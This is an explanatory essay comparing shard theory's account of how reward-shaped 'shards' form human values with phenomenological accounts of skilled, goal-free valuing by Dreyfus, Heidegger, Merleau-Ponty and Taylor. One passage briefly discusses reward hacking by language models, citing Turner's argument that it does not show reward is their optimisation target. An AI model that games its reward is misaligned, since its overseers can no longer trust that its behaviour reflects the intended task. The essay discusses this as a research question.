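# Shard theory and practice-based accounts of human value

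## What picture of human values do shard theory and the phenomenologists both reject?

Shard theory is an account of what human values are and how people come to have them. *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of posts by Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues on the online forum LessWrong, treats a value as a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. Love of a friend and desire for a donut both count as values. A "shard" is a set of such influences that grew out of similar past rewards.

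Practice-based accounts of value are older than shard theory and grew out of phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from first-person experience and describes how people deal with the world around them. On these accounts, valuing consists first in taking part competently in shared activities, such as cooking for guests or playing tennis, and only later in stating goals. Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty are two of phenomenology's central figures. Hubert Dreyfus used their work to criticize artificial intelligence research, and Charles Taylor developed a related view of people as creatures who interpret themselves.

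Shard theorists and phenomenologists both reject a picture of the person familiar from economics and decision theory. In this picture, a person has a single ranking of outcomes that stays the same across situations, and acts to bring about the highest-ranked outcome they can.

### The maximising picture

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected number. For an action *a*, the expected number is

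$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where *U(o)* is the utility of outcome *o* and *P(o | a)* is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to cross town for dinner with a friend or stay in and watch a film. She values the dinner at 10, the film at 6 and a night stranded at the station at 0. If she thinks the trains have an 80 per cent chance of running, going is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so she goes. At 50 per cent, going is worth only 5, so she stays in.

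Economists like this model because three numbers and a probability determine both the decision and the point at which it flips (60 per cent). An economist can also work backwards, inferring a person's relative values from the odds at which she changes her mind. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function if she meets four conditions: she can compare any two gambles, her preferences do not run in circles, she does not reverse a preference over a vanishingly small change in the odds, and she keeps two gambles in the same order when each is mixed with the same third prospect. On this view, circular preferences look like a mistake. Someone who prefers dinner to the film, the film to a walk and the walk to dinner would pay a little for each swap and end up back where she began with less money.

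Each number is attached to an outcome and doesn't depend on when or where the person chooses. Dinner with the friend is worth 10 whether the person is choosing at the office on Tuesday or at the station on Friday, and whether or not the friend is there. If circumstances matter, a decision theorist includes them in the outcome ("dinner with a friend who has just lost her job") and gives that outcome its own number. Many economists claim only that people choose as if they had such a function. The critics reject the stronger claim that this is what valuing consists in, or at least a good model of it.

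The picture also appeals to people who build machines because it divides the work between the designer, who writes down what is good, and the machine, which finds out how to get it. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Turner described a designer who supplies a rule and an AI that surveys the outcomes it could bring about and works out which is best. He objected to this approach because he thought maximising an objective was an unnatural frame for the properties people want from a powerful AI system. His objection was about machines, and the theory of human values came a year later.

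### Reward and utility

Shard theorists borrow their account of learning from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and acts, and a number called the reward follows. The rule that takes the agent from situations to actions is its policy. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become likelier in similar situations. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest such algorithms, the adjustment is

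$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here *θ* stands for the policy's adjustable settings, *π(a | s)* for the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, *R* for the total reward that followed, and *α* for a small step size. The gradient (the term with *∇*) points towards settings that would have made the action the agent just took more likely, and *R* determines how far to move.

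*R* scales a change to the agent from outside, and the formula doesn't require the agent to know about *R*, predict it or want it. Turner (2022) built an argument on this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Utility measures how good an outcome is, whereas reward is a training signal that changes the learner. When someone eats pizza with friends and the taste releases reward in the brain, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to eating it. Those thoughts were probably about the friends, the nearby shop and being hungry, and need not have been about reward. According to Turner, most practitioners nonetheless treat a reward for putting away trash as a measure of how good it is to have the trash put away. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy take a somewhat similar view in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where they describe reward functions as expressions of human goals,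 distorted by people's beliefs about how to reach them.

Turner thinks some people do pursue reward. Someone who eats the pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be may come to care about reward as such. In 2023 he added a note restricting the post to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of what actions lead to. How far the argument applies to human brains is disputed, but the distinction itself does not depend on the answer. *Two notions of a goal* separates the measure of success that shapes an agent from the states the agent then aims at, and notes that people, unlike a machine whose training has ended, go on being shaped while they act. Even if the woman sometimes does chase reward, a complete record of what has rewarded her would not be her utility function, and it would not show that she has one.

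### From symbolic AI to shards

Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s when, according to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), his students told him that the computer had made the theories of knowledge in his courses obsolete. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation where his brother Stuart worked, hired him to assess its AI programme. His report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", came out in 1965 over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose work it attacked. His book *What Computers Can't Do* followed in 1972. Dreyfus criticised symbolic AI, the research programme that treats intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by formal rules. He argued that it assumed people can express everything they understand in context-independent rules, and often also that the knowable world consists of determinate elements, each independent of the others.

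Dreyfus set out to attack symbolic AI, not decision theory, but a utility function over outcomes needs something like the same two assumptions. One has to identify the outcomes before assigning them numbers, and a fixed rule then combines the numbers. If Dreyfus is right about context-free elements, the utility function faces a serious problem as a description of people.

Taylor criticized a view closer to this picture. Abbey, in *Charles Taylor*, places him in Heidegger's line because he held that human beings are self-interpreting creatures. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), Taylor argued against a social science built on "brute data", meaning data that no rival interpretation could call into question, and he counted computer-based theories of intelligence as a more rigorous statement of the same ambition. His essay "Responsibility for Self" (1976), revised in 1985 as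 "What is Human Agency?", introduced strong evaluation, his term for judging one's desires as worthy or unworthy and not only as stronger or weaker. *Strong evaluations* describes his contrasting figure, the "simple weigher", whose preferences lack depth and have no bearing on what kind of person to be. The woman with her three numbers is a simple weigher, at least as the example presents her. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, quotes Taylor's harsh remark that "the complete Utilitarian would be an impossibly shallow character".

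By the late 1980s symbolic AI was struggling and researchers had returned to neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, without anyone writing out their rules in advance. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus cautiously welcomed them, because a network that behaved intelligently without a theory of its domain would suggest that Heidegger had been right about people. But they had reservations about how networks would generalise. A network has to treat new cases as similar to old ones, but any two things are similar in countless ways, and the similarities people notice depend on human bodies, needs and culture.

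Dreyfus revised his book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) was more favourable to neural networks, and offered them as a model of how past experience can shape a response without any stored memory of particular cases. He also briefly discussed reinforcement learning, noting that the researcher defines what counts as success, while for an agent in the world success depends on some measure of satisfaction. Dreyfus had therefore reached the technical starting point of shard theory, and raised a doubt about it, twenty years before the shard theory posts appeared.

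Dreyfus was a poor forecaster of AI. His 1965 report named four areas of stagnation: game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks outperformed humans in all of them except problem solving, and the gap there has since narrowed. However, these systems were not the rule-following programs Dreyfus had criticised, and his account of how people value things does not depend on what machines can do.

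The shard theory posts began on 14 July 2022. Pope was a doctoral student in computer science, Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Charles Foster and Logan Smith wrote with them. They became interested in people through AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans intend, because they thought human beings were a neglected source of evidence about it. Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes the work as applying ideas from modern machine learning to the question of how agents learn values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers reward and strengthens whatever thoughts led to the meeting. This produces a "friendship-shard", which pushes for spending time with the friend when the friend is nearby. The woman deciding about dinner would then be influenced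 by earlier evenings, more strongly at some moments than at others, without needing a 10 in her head.

### Five claims and three verdicts

The humanist critique is the argument, made by Dreyfus, Taylor and others, that formal models of mind and choice misdescribe how people understand and value things. It contains at least five separate claims, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

1. Most valuing is tacit. In Heidegger's example, someone using a hammer exercises a skill that, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus put it, need not be represented in the mind. People do also deliberate, but Dreyfus thinks they do so only when something interrupts fluent action, and against a background of further fluent action.

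2. Nobody can list it fully. Tacit knowledge might still be a rulebook that no one has bothered to write down. Dreyfus denies this on the ground that there are more situations than anyone can name or define, so that no teacher can give a learner a list of what to do in each. Dreyfus and Dreyfus add the case of Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's mentor, who spent twenty-five years trying to spell out how people represent everyday objects and concluded that phenomenology was an "infinite task". One man's failure to finish proves little, and the argument from the number of situations has to carry most of the weight.

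3. The situation determines what is relevant. An early example from Dreyfus is a bet on a horse. Usually the horse's age, jockey and past performance are enough to go on, but on a particular afternoon the deciding fact may be that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Nobody could check every possibility of that kind in advance. A utility function gives no help here, because someone must already have decided which features make two outcomes different before assigning numbers to them.

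4. Self-interpretation partly constitutes values. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* Taylor calls man "a self-interpreting animal" and argues that the meanings things have for a person do not exist independently of that person's interpretation of them. Say the woman stays in, puts it down to tiredness, and realises a month later that she resents her friend. For Taylor this realisation is more than a correct report, since coming to see oneself clearly changes what one sees. The word "partly" matters, because he also allows that people delude themselves.

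5. People hold norms in common. A subordinate's manner can be deferential, cringing, mildly mocking or insolent, and Taylor points out that these possibilities exist only in a society that has relations of command, along with the practices that sustain them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus likewise hold that intelligence needs goals that a person picks up from an ongoing culture.

Shard theorists might respond to each of these claims in one of three ways. One is to concede the claim, which they do if they assert it in a sense that Dreyfus or Taylor would recognise and their theory would fail without it.

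Shard theorists recast a phenomenological claim if they keep the observation but replace the reason for it with a causal mechanism. For example, they might agree that nobody can write out a person's values, and explain that the relevant influences are scattered over billions of connections in the brain. Dreyfus drew the same conclusion from the open-endedness of situations. A good enough brain scan might solve the problem of scattered connections, but it would not make situations any less open-ended.

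Shard theorists lose a claim if it could be false without their having to change their description of a person. A theory would lose self-interpretation, for example, if it described someone who reflects on her motives in exactly the same terms as someone who never does. To test for common norms, we can compare a community with scattered hermits who have each acquired the same habits by chance. If shard theorists can say no more about the community than about the hermits, their account leaves out the community.

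## How does shard theory say a value forms and acts?

Pope and Turner set out their mechanism in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* in September 2022. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, later introduced shard theory as a perspective that looks for similarities between AI training and human learning within a single lifetime. According to shard theory, evolution supplied a learning system and some fairly simple sources of reward, and a person's values develop from her experiences after that.

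### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns from scratch. Genes set its broad layout, including roughly which regions connect to which, but the fine connections start out close to random, like those in an artificial neural network before training.

Shard theory also assumes that the brain learns by predicting. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, such as an edge in the visual field or the arrival of a familiar face, and adjusts when a prediction fails. This produces a world model, a learned picture of how things are and what would follow from one's actions.

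Shard theory's remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Inborn circuits in the brainstem and midbrain release reward in response to certain events. Credit assignment determines which thoughts or actions the reward strengthens.

Shard theory relies on learning from scratch mainly to argue that genes do not write values into the brain directly. Turner compares the genes to an engineer who wants an AI to care about trees. Before training, the engineer can't write code that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows where in the network the concept of a tree will end up. The same problem limits what genes can do. They can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, since the nerves from the tongue arrive at a predictable place, but they can't easily build one that fires whenever a person thinks about death, status or her family,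 because each brain stores those concepts somewhere slightly different. So if nearly all people care about their families, the explanation must be less direct.

How directly genes can reach learned concepts is disputed. One commenter suggested that genes could store a few compressed examples of a thing and, once the brain had matured, pick out the neurons that responded to them most. In 2022, Turner's estimates of the chance that genes reach several such concepts ranged from 3 to 8 per cent. He raised the figure to 30 per cent in October 2024, after learning about gradient routing, a training technique that steers what a network learns about a topic into a chosen part of the network. If evolution produced a similar mechanism, an inborn circuit might be wired to roughly the part of the brain where a concept forms.

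### From reflex to plan

Pope and Turner suppose that genes build a circuit that releases reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. They use sugar because they can say what such a circuit would detect. They admit that they can't yet do this for the embarrassment someone feels after sending a drunken text message, since evolution is unlikely to have given people a detector for drunken texts. They also call the whole story speculation, and leave out the hedges only for brevity.

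A baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and take a sip. Sugar reaches her tongue, reward follows, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led to the sip. At this age, the result is little more than a reflex to move her arm towards a juice pouch when one is in the middle of her visual field. She can't respond to juice behind her, because her brain doesn't represent juice she can't see.

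Later she has a rough world model, which includes some objects that are out of sight. One day she happens to turn round when there is juice behind her, and the old reflex takes over and she drinks. Reward now strengthens the grab and also strengthens turning round when her brain represents juice as being behind her. After enough such episodes, she turns round because the juice is there.

In shard theory, planning requires few additional mechanisms. In learning to predict, the baby has already learned what tends to follow from her movements. A rule such as "if this movement would bring juice into view, make it" uses those predictions, and when the rule works, reward strengthens it like any other. A few of these rules in sequence form a crude plan.

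By now other kinds of reward have given the child other habits, some of which draw her towards friendly adults. If she kept switching between the juice and her father, she would get neither. She is therefore more likely to be rewarded if she settles on one plan and carries it through, and something in the brain has to combine the competing pulls into a single decision.

### Why the child values juice and not reward

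Although reward did all of the shaping in this story, Pope and Turner don't expect the child to end up wanting reward. They argue, as Turner did about the pizza, that credit assignment can strengthen only what was going on in her brain at the time. Her decision to turn round involved the concept of juice but no rule of the form "if this leads to activity in my sugar circuit, do it", so credit assignment had no such rule to strengthen.

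*Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar argument about a robot that puts away trash in a blue room. All its successes happen near blue walls, but nobody expects it to put trash away for the sake of blue walls. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds less like something anyone would want.

The comparison with blue walls isn't quite fair, because the walls stay blue whatever the robot does, while reward arrives only when it succeeds. A child also gets reward from juice, cake and praise alike, so all of them could strengthen a thought about what they have in common. Turner concedes something similar. If an agent has a wide range of tasks, every task might strengthen its thinking about reward, while each specialised habit is strengthened only by its own task. He expects intelligent learners to care about reward somewhat, but only secondarily.

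The contrary expectation has some mathematics behind it. Value iteration, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate *V(s)* of the long-run reward available from each situation *s*, and repeatedly updates it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

*R(s, a)* is the immediate reward for action *a*, *P(s' | s, a)* is the probability that the action leads to situation *s'*, and *γ* is a discount, slightly below one, on later reward. Each update passes value back one step, from a situation to the situations that lead to it. After enough updates, a large reward affects the estimate for every situation from which the agent can reach it, and the agent's best policy is to collect as much reward as possible.

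Turner points out that if cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a person who learned this way would inevitably set off to get it. People don't, he argues, because they learn from what they actually do, and they don't try everything; an agent that tried every action even once would soon die.

Turner thinks people usually don't "wirehead", or stimulate their own reward circuits directly, because they already have other values by the time they understand what cocaine or an electrode in the brain would do to them. Someone who loves juice, for example, has a reason to refuse the electrode if she foresees that she'd drink less juice with it.

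This reasoning applies to someone who hasn't yet tried the electrode. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a lever that stimulated parts of their brains, and some pressed it to exhaustion while ignoring food. Once an animal has pressed the lever, the reward strengthens lever-pressing, so Turner's account predicts trouble from then on. He advises keeping cocaine away from children until they can understand its effects. Addiction is therefore compatible with the theory, but the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller fairly complains that it doesn't explain why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others do not. He also thinks billions of people already hack their own reward systems with social media, television and video games.

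A footnote of Turner's raises a more awkward problem for his claim that people mainly value things other than reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He then guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the same thing as reward, most people would be reward optimisers about pizza. Turner doubts that pleasure and reward are the same but says he doesn't know how they are related, and his claim depends partly on the answer.

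In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws one of his earlier arguments about machines. He used to think reward-seeking would have to develop early in training, before a system knew what reward was. But language models read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so the argument fails for them. He still thinks it works for people, who come to care about friends and interests long before they hear of the brain's reward system.

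### Shards, contexts and bids

The child now has a juice shard, which includes everything that sugar has strengthened in her and that steers her towards juice. A subshard is one component of it, such as the reflex to grab a pouch in front of her. Shards are generally most active in situations like those where reward strengthened them. Turner took the name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "shard of desire". He proposed it partly because crystals also start small and grow, and are pieces of something larger.

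"Circumstances" here means a shard's context, which consists only of the signals that reach the relevant circuit from the rest of the brain. So a donut two metres away makes no difference to someone who hasn't noticed it, but thinking of a donut can have an effect even in an empty room. Two people at the same table may be in quite different contexts, and one person's context may change when she remembers a doctor's appointment.

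A bid is a shard's push for or against a plan under consideration. When the juice shard is active, it affects the brain in ways that have tended to lead to juice. It may bid for a plan that the world model predicts will lead to juice, or trigger a memory of drinking juice at a useful moment.

Pope and Turner contrast a shard's bidding with a utility function. A utility function only grades outcomes, so something else has to come up with the options and compare their scores. A shard pushes for or against a decision only while it is active. It also helps determine which options come to mind. Turner thinks a reflective person's shards might eventually settle into something like a utility function, but on this account nobody starts out with one.

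Shards range in sophistication from a reflex to something that uses the world model to plan years ahead. Although shards bid, Pope and Turner don't consider them full subagents with their own world models and their own space to think in. They estimate that most shards optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. One commenter doubted that shards share the world model so fully, since people who are upset recall unhappy events more easily. The juice shard also includes the memory that licking the pouch tasted sweet, which is itself a tiny model of the world. Turner presented his own view as a guess.

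Readers have also complained about the word "value". Most philosophers would use "desire" for what Pope and Turner call a value, since a person can believe that something is good without feeling drawn to it. Pope and Turner replied that someone who never acts to promote a thing doesn't value it in the sense that matters for alignment, because an AI that merely believed human flourishing to be good would be a failure. This is a sensible reason for wanting a certain kind of machine, but it is less convincing as a description of people, who often sincerely hold values that they fail to live up to.

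On this view, the definition of context also explains why people can't list all their values. Someone who writes out what she cares about does so in one mental context, with only some shards active. She can imagine other situations and add the values they bring up, but she can't imagine every context. This is why moral theories run into counterexamples so easily. A philosopher devises a principle that fits the shards active at the time, and then someone describes a case that activates others.

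### The donut and the sweets aisle

Pope and Turner give no formula for combining bids. The example that follows is the writer's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a man has two relevant shards, one for donuts and one for health, and that their bids add up to the log-odds of his eating a donut:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_{\text{donut}} + b_{\text{health}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_{\text{donut}} + b_{\text{health}})}}$$

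Here *p* is the probability that he eats the donut. If the bids cancel out, *p* is 50 per cent.

In the shop he can see and smell the donuts, so the donut shard bids +2. The health shard bids only −1, because nothing there reminds him of his health. The total is +1, which gives a probability of about 73 per cent. At home the donut shard bids only +0.3, while the health shard, with the bathroom scales in view, bids −1.5. The total is −1.2, which gives a probability of about 23 per cent. He has the same shards in both places, but they are active to different degrees.

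Now suppose he is at home planning a trip to the supermarket. One route goes through the sweets aisle and the other round it. His world model correctly predicts that he'll eat a donut about 73 per cent of the time if he walks through the aisle, but only about 23 per cent of the time if he takes the detour, because his state of mind will stay much as it is now. At home his shards bid −1.2 in total against eating a donut. If the bid against a route is proportional to the chance that it ends in a donut, the route through the aisle gets about −0.88 and the detour about −0.28. He takes the detour unless the bid against the extra walking is stronger than the difference of 0.6.

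Pope and Turner use the sweets aisle to illustrate this. Someone who maximised a utility function over sweets, health and leisure would have no reason to avoid the aisle, because he would buy a donut only if it were worth eating. Avoiding the aisle makes sense only for someone who expects to decide differently once he is there. The shards that can plan ahead keep him away so that the sweets shard never becomes fully active.

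However, economists can model temptation. In some of their models, a person gets utility from the menu of options as well as from the option chosen, so a menu with a donut on it can be worse than the same menu without one. These models fit the behaviour, but the shard account has the advantage of explaining why the donut's presence should matter, by tracing the effect to how the man learned to like donuts.

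The additive rule is only one possibility. Neuroscientists describe the brain of the lamprey, a primitive jawless fish, in terms much like Pope and Turner's. Separate regions send bids for actions such as fleeing a predator or building a nest, and a deep brain structure selects the strongest and suppresses the rest. If the man's brain worked that way, he would always eat the donut in the shop, where +2 beats −1, and never at home. The resemblance makes the idea of bidding more plausible, but the lamprey's regions specialise in particular behaviours, and treating learned influences scattered over a human cortex the same way requires a further assumption.

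### The objection from heritability

Miller argued in October 2022 that shard theory is close to a "blank slate" view, in which people acquire nearly all their values from experience, and he cited a large body of evidence against any such view. Heritability is the share of the variation among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. The heritability of political values is about 0.4, and religious and moral attitudes are heritable too. Growing up in the same family usually accounts for much less of the variation.

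He added that if genes only set up basic reward circuits and experience took over from there, heritability should fall with age. Instead it often rises, as with intelligence, where it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He also rejected the argument that genes can't locate learned concepts, pointing out that genes can build a spine or heart without access to the finished structure.

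Pope replied that he had never denied any of this. He guessed that genes explain roughly half the variation in a typical trait, including values, and he took shard theory to be about how they do so. Reward circuits can differ between people, and a small difference in what a child finds rewarding could lead to a large difference in the adult. The circuits also operate throughout life, so their influence can accumulate.

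Another participant in the exchange gave the example of a girl whose inborn rewards dispose her towards authoritarian politics. She won't show this disposition before she has heard an authoritarian argument. By adulthood she will have heard several and found them appealing. On this view, heritability should rise with age.

This seems to be an adequate answer to the twin studies. Heritability figures describe variation in a population, and we can't tell from them whether genes wire in a value or make certain experiences more rewarding. Pope also argues that most of the brain must be learned because the genome has only about 3 billion base pairs. This argument is weaker, because a short program can produce a very long output if the output is regular enough.

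Experiments on rats are a bigger problem for the theory than the twin studies. When rats run short of salt, they approach cues that they associate with extremely salty water, even if they have only ever found that water disgusting. No past reward can have strengthened this behaviour. Apparently, a new bodily need combines with what the animal already knows about where the salt is to change what it wants. New mothers caring for their first litter raise a similar difficulty. Shard theorists can add inborn mechanisms of this kind to the theory, but each one reduces how much of behaviour is explained by past reward.

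Turner told Miller that learning from scratch isn't essential to the mechanism, though if it proved false he would start to wonder what else influences human decisions. That leaves the theory without a good account of the rewards themselves. Sugar is easy to explain, but shard theorists haven't said which inborn circuits lead most people to care about their children or their reputation.

### The objection from top-down thinking

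Rishika Bose's *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024) compares the theory with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. Bose found that its emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to whatever has accompanied or led to reward. In one experiment Bose describes, people searched for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. Circles in the rewarded colours soon caught their attention automatically, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system.

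But Bose points out that conditioning is only one kind of learning, and that attention also works in the other direction. Someone reaches for a carton of juice, remembers that it belongs to a colleague, and stops. If she is on a diet, she may choose water instead. If she then recalls hearing that diets are bad for mental health, she may relent. Conscious thought connects experiences that have little in common, so Bose thinks people learn values less locally than shard theory implies. People can also come to like something through conditioning without forming a concept of it, whereas Pope and Turner's juice shard depends on the concept of juice.

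Pope and Turner's definitions provide a partial answer. The context of a shard is whatever reaches it from the rest of the brain, so thinking of the colleague changes the context and could activate a shard for getting on with people. A shard for staying healthy can likewise steer someone away from a sweet shop before the sweets have any effect. But whether the person drinks the juice or leaves it, the choice can be explained afterwards by saying that the shard behind it was stronger. Until someone can identify shards and their triggers independently of the choice, the theory will explain such cases more easily than it predicts them.

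Bose makes another point that can't be answered by changing definitions. People imitate each other a great deal, and Bose suspects that most of the concepts behind their long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. The juice story leaves out this kind of learning. The baby learns from juice, and the only other person in the story is a friendly adult who competes with the juice for her attention.

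Pope and Turner acknowledge that the 2022 post leaves out moral philosophy, values absorbed from the surrounding culture, and learning by imitation, among other topics. The mechanism does allow other people to be sources of reward. CHAI, Turner's centre in Berkeley, notes that a friend's smile can also strengthen a decision to tell a joke. But a child can want to be a nurse or a footballer years before she has done anything that a nurse or footballer does. One reader of the theory argued that people pick up most of their values through language, much as they learn to predict the next word, with inborn drives giving those words their initial force. Pope and Turner already assume that the brain learns by predicting, which gives them part of an explanation. In the juice story, though, the child uses prediction only to get what she has already learned to want through reward.

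## How do phenomenologists say people value things without representing a goal?

By the end of Pope and Turner's juice story, the child has a concept of juice and makes plans to get it. Phenomenologists usually start with an adult doing something she is already good at, and they find that she often has no goal in mind. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991) discuss a simple example from the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, which they take more seriously than he did. Someone senses that the man she is talking to is embarrassed, and she changes the subject. She has acted kindly in response to his feelings without ever making it her goal to spare them.

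### How to argue from a description

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* (2011), Heidegger used phenomenology to look for structures that ordinary experience presupposes but that a description of how things seem would not by itself reveal. He regarded every account of these structures as an interpretation that a better one could replace.

Phenomenologists argue, roughly, that if people consult a goal whenever they act, we should find the goal in a careful description of someone acting, or else have a good reason to think it is hidden. Dreyfus and Dreyfus recommend describing everyday conduct first and only then asking when people begin to deliberate. They think philosophers have usually started with deliberation, because it is effortful and easy to notice, and then assumed that fluent action contains a faster or unconscious version of it.

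A person can report that she had no goal in mind, but her report can't rule out a goal that her brain represents unconsciously. Dreyfus therefore also draws on experiments and on a theory of how brains guide movement.

### The hammer and the carpenter

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger argued that people ordinarily encounter things as equipment, meaning as things for some task. A carpenter who is hammering well focuses on the work. He isn't aware of the hammer as an object with a certain weight and length, and he is barely aware of himself. If the hammer is too heavy, he notices it only as too heavy for this job. If he stops working and studies it, it becomes a plain object with a measurable mass. Heidegger called equipment in use "ready-to-hand" and the plain object "present-at-hand". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some sympathetic readers doubt that skilled workers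 are ever quite this absorbed, since a faint awareness of one's own body rarely disappears.

A carpenter hammers to fasten boards together, and fastens boards to make a shelter. Heidegger thought every such series ends in a way of being someone, so the carpenter ultimately acts for the sake of being a carpenter. Being a carpenter isn't a goal he can complete, as making a shelter is, and he doesn't need to think about it while he works. Justin White makes the same point about parents in *Skillful Coping and the Nature of Everyday Expertise*. A mother can look after her child with great skill without thinking of herself as a parent, and she stops to ask what a parent should do only when she is already unsure how to go on. She learned the role from the people around her.

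Heidegger used this account against René Descartes, who on his reading began with a world of bare, present-at-hand objects. Starting there, we have to explain how anything comes to be useful or good, and we naturally do so by adding value as a further property. A hammer is then a lump of steel and wood that has a certain weight and length and is also good for driving nails. A decision theorist does something similar by describing an outcome first and then giving it a number. Heidegger replied that a value added in this way would be just one more property of a bare object. Adding more properties lengthens the description but never captures the hammer as the carpenter knows it. He thought we first experience things as already meaningful. People hear a motorcycle or a woodpecker, and it takes an artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise.

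The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this argument incomplete at best. A defender of Descartes can reply that being good for driving nails is a definite property, which a hammer has in certain contexts of use. Listing all such properties would be very hard, because every tool is connected with so many others, but Heidegger needs to show that it is impossible. Dreyfus tried to complete the argument with the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Someone with a list of properties knows that the hammer is good for some tasks and bad for others, whereas the carpenter knows how to use it. If know-how can't be reduced to knowledge of facts, no list can include everything the carpenter knows.

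Many but not all philosophers accept that assumption. The motorcycle example doesn't help much either, because the brain could process raw sound before anyone hears anything. Heidegger's description still fits how value usually figures in action, because the carpenter doesn't consult the list, even if someone could write it.

### The tennis swing and the soap bubble

Heidegger said little about the body in *Being and Time*, but Merleau-Ponty made it central in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), and Dreyfus took two ideas from him. The first, the "intentional arc", is a feedback loop between a person's skills and the way things look to her. What she learns changes how situations appear, and as she distinguishes them more finely, they call for finer responses. In White's example, a knife on the counter looks like something to chop with when a cook is about to slice onions, and like something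 to put away when she is clearing up.

"Maximal grip" is the tendency to move towards a better hold on one's situation. In front of a painting, people step back or lean in until they can see both the whole and its parts. When they feel too close, they relieve the feeling by moving back, without first working out the right distance.

Dreyfus uses the example of a tennis swing. A beginner tries to keep her eye on the ball and her racket perpendicular to the court. An expert who is playing well feels her arm rise and move into a position that fits the court, the oncoming ball and her running opponent. She can sense whether she is getting closer to a good stroke, but she couldn't say what angle the racket should be at and may not notice the angle at all. Dreyfus borrows Merleau-Ponty's comparison with a soap bubble. The film starts out misshapen, and it becomes a sphere because each bit of soap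 responds to the forces next to it, without anything in the process having to represent a sphere.

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, thought that an action needs a condition for success, which the agent must have in mind or at least be able to entertain as a goal. Dreyfus agrees that a player's stroke can succeed or fail, but denies that she must represent what would make it succeed. Searle also asked how her movement would then differ from one caused by an electrode in her brain. Dreyfus answered that she lets the situation move her and can stop if she wants to.

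Searle also replied that the player does have a goal, which is to win the point. Dreyfus partly agrees. But there are countless ways to try to win a point, and the goal doesn't determine which spin she puts on the ball. An Air Force study that Dreyfus describes in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* supports him on such details. Flight instructors taught beginners a rule for the order in which to scan their instruments, and believed they followed it themselves. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes in simulated flight, the order varied with the situation and fitted no rule that anyone could find. The instructors were presumably aiming to fly the plane, but they can't have been aiming at a scanning pattern they didn't know about.

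This leaves a puzzle about how anyone gets closer to a goal that she doesn't represent. In the children's game of hot and cold, the seeker doesn't know where the object is, but the person calling out "hot" does. Dreyfus finds an answer in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. According to Freeman, a rabbit's successes and failures change the connections in its brain. When it is in a familiar kind of situation again, its brain activity behaves like a ball on a hilly landscape and tends to roll into the nearest valley. A simple equation for this kind of system (a textbook form, and not Freeman's own model) is

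$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\nabla E(x)$$

where *x* is the current state, *E(x)* is the height of the landscape there, and the right-hand side points in the steepest direction downhill. The system needs only the slope at the point it has reached. It never has to look up where the bottom is, any more than a river does.

A critic can fairly object that the goal is still there, in the shape of the landscape. Dreyfus partly concedes this, allowing that one could call the valley a representation in a very weak sense, since it carries past experience and leads to action. His claim is narrower than the title *Intelligence without representation* suggests. He denies that the player has a conscious or unconscious description of the perfect stroke against which she checks her movements.

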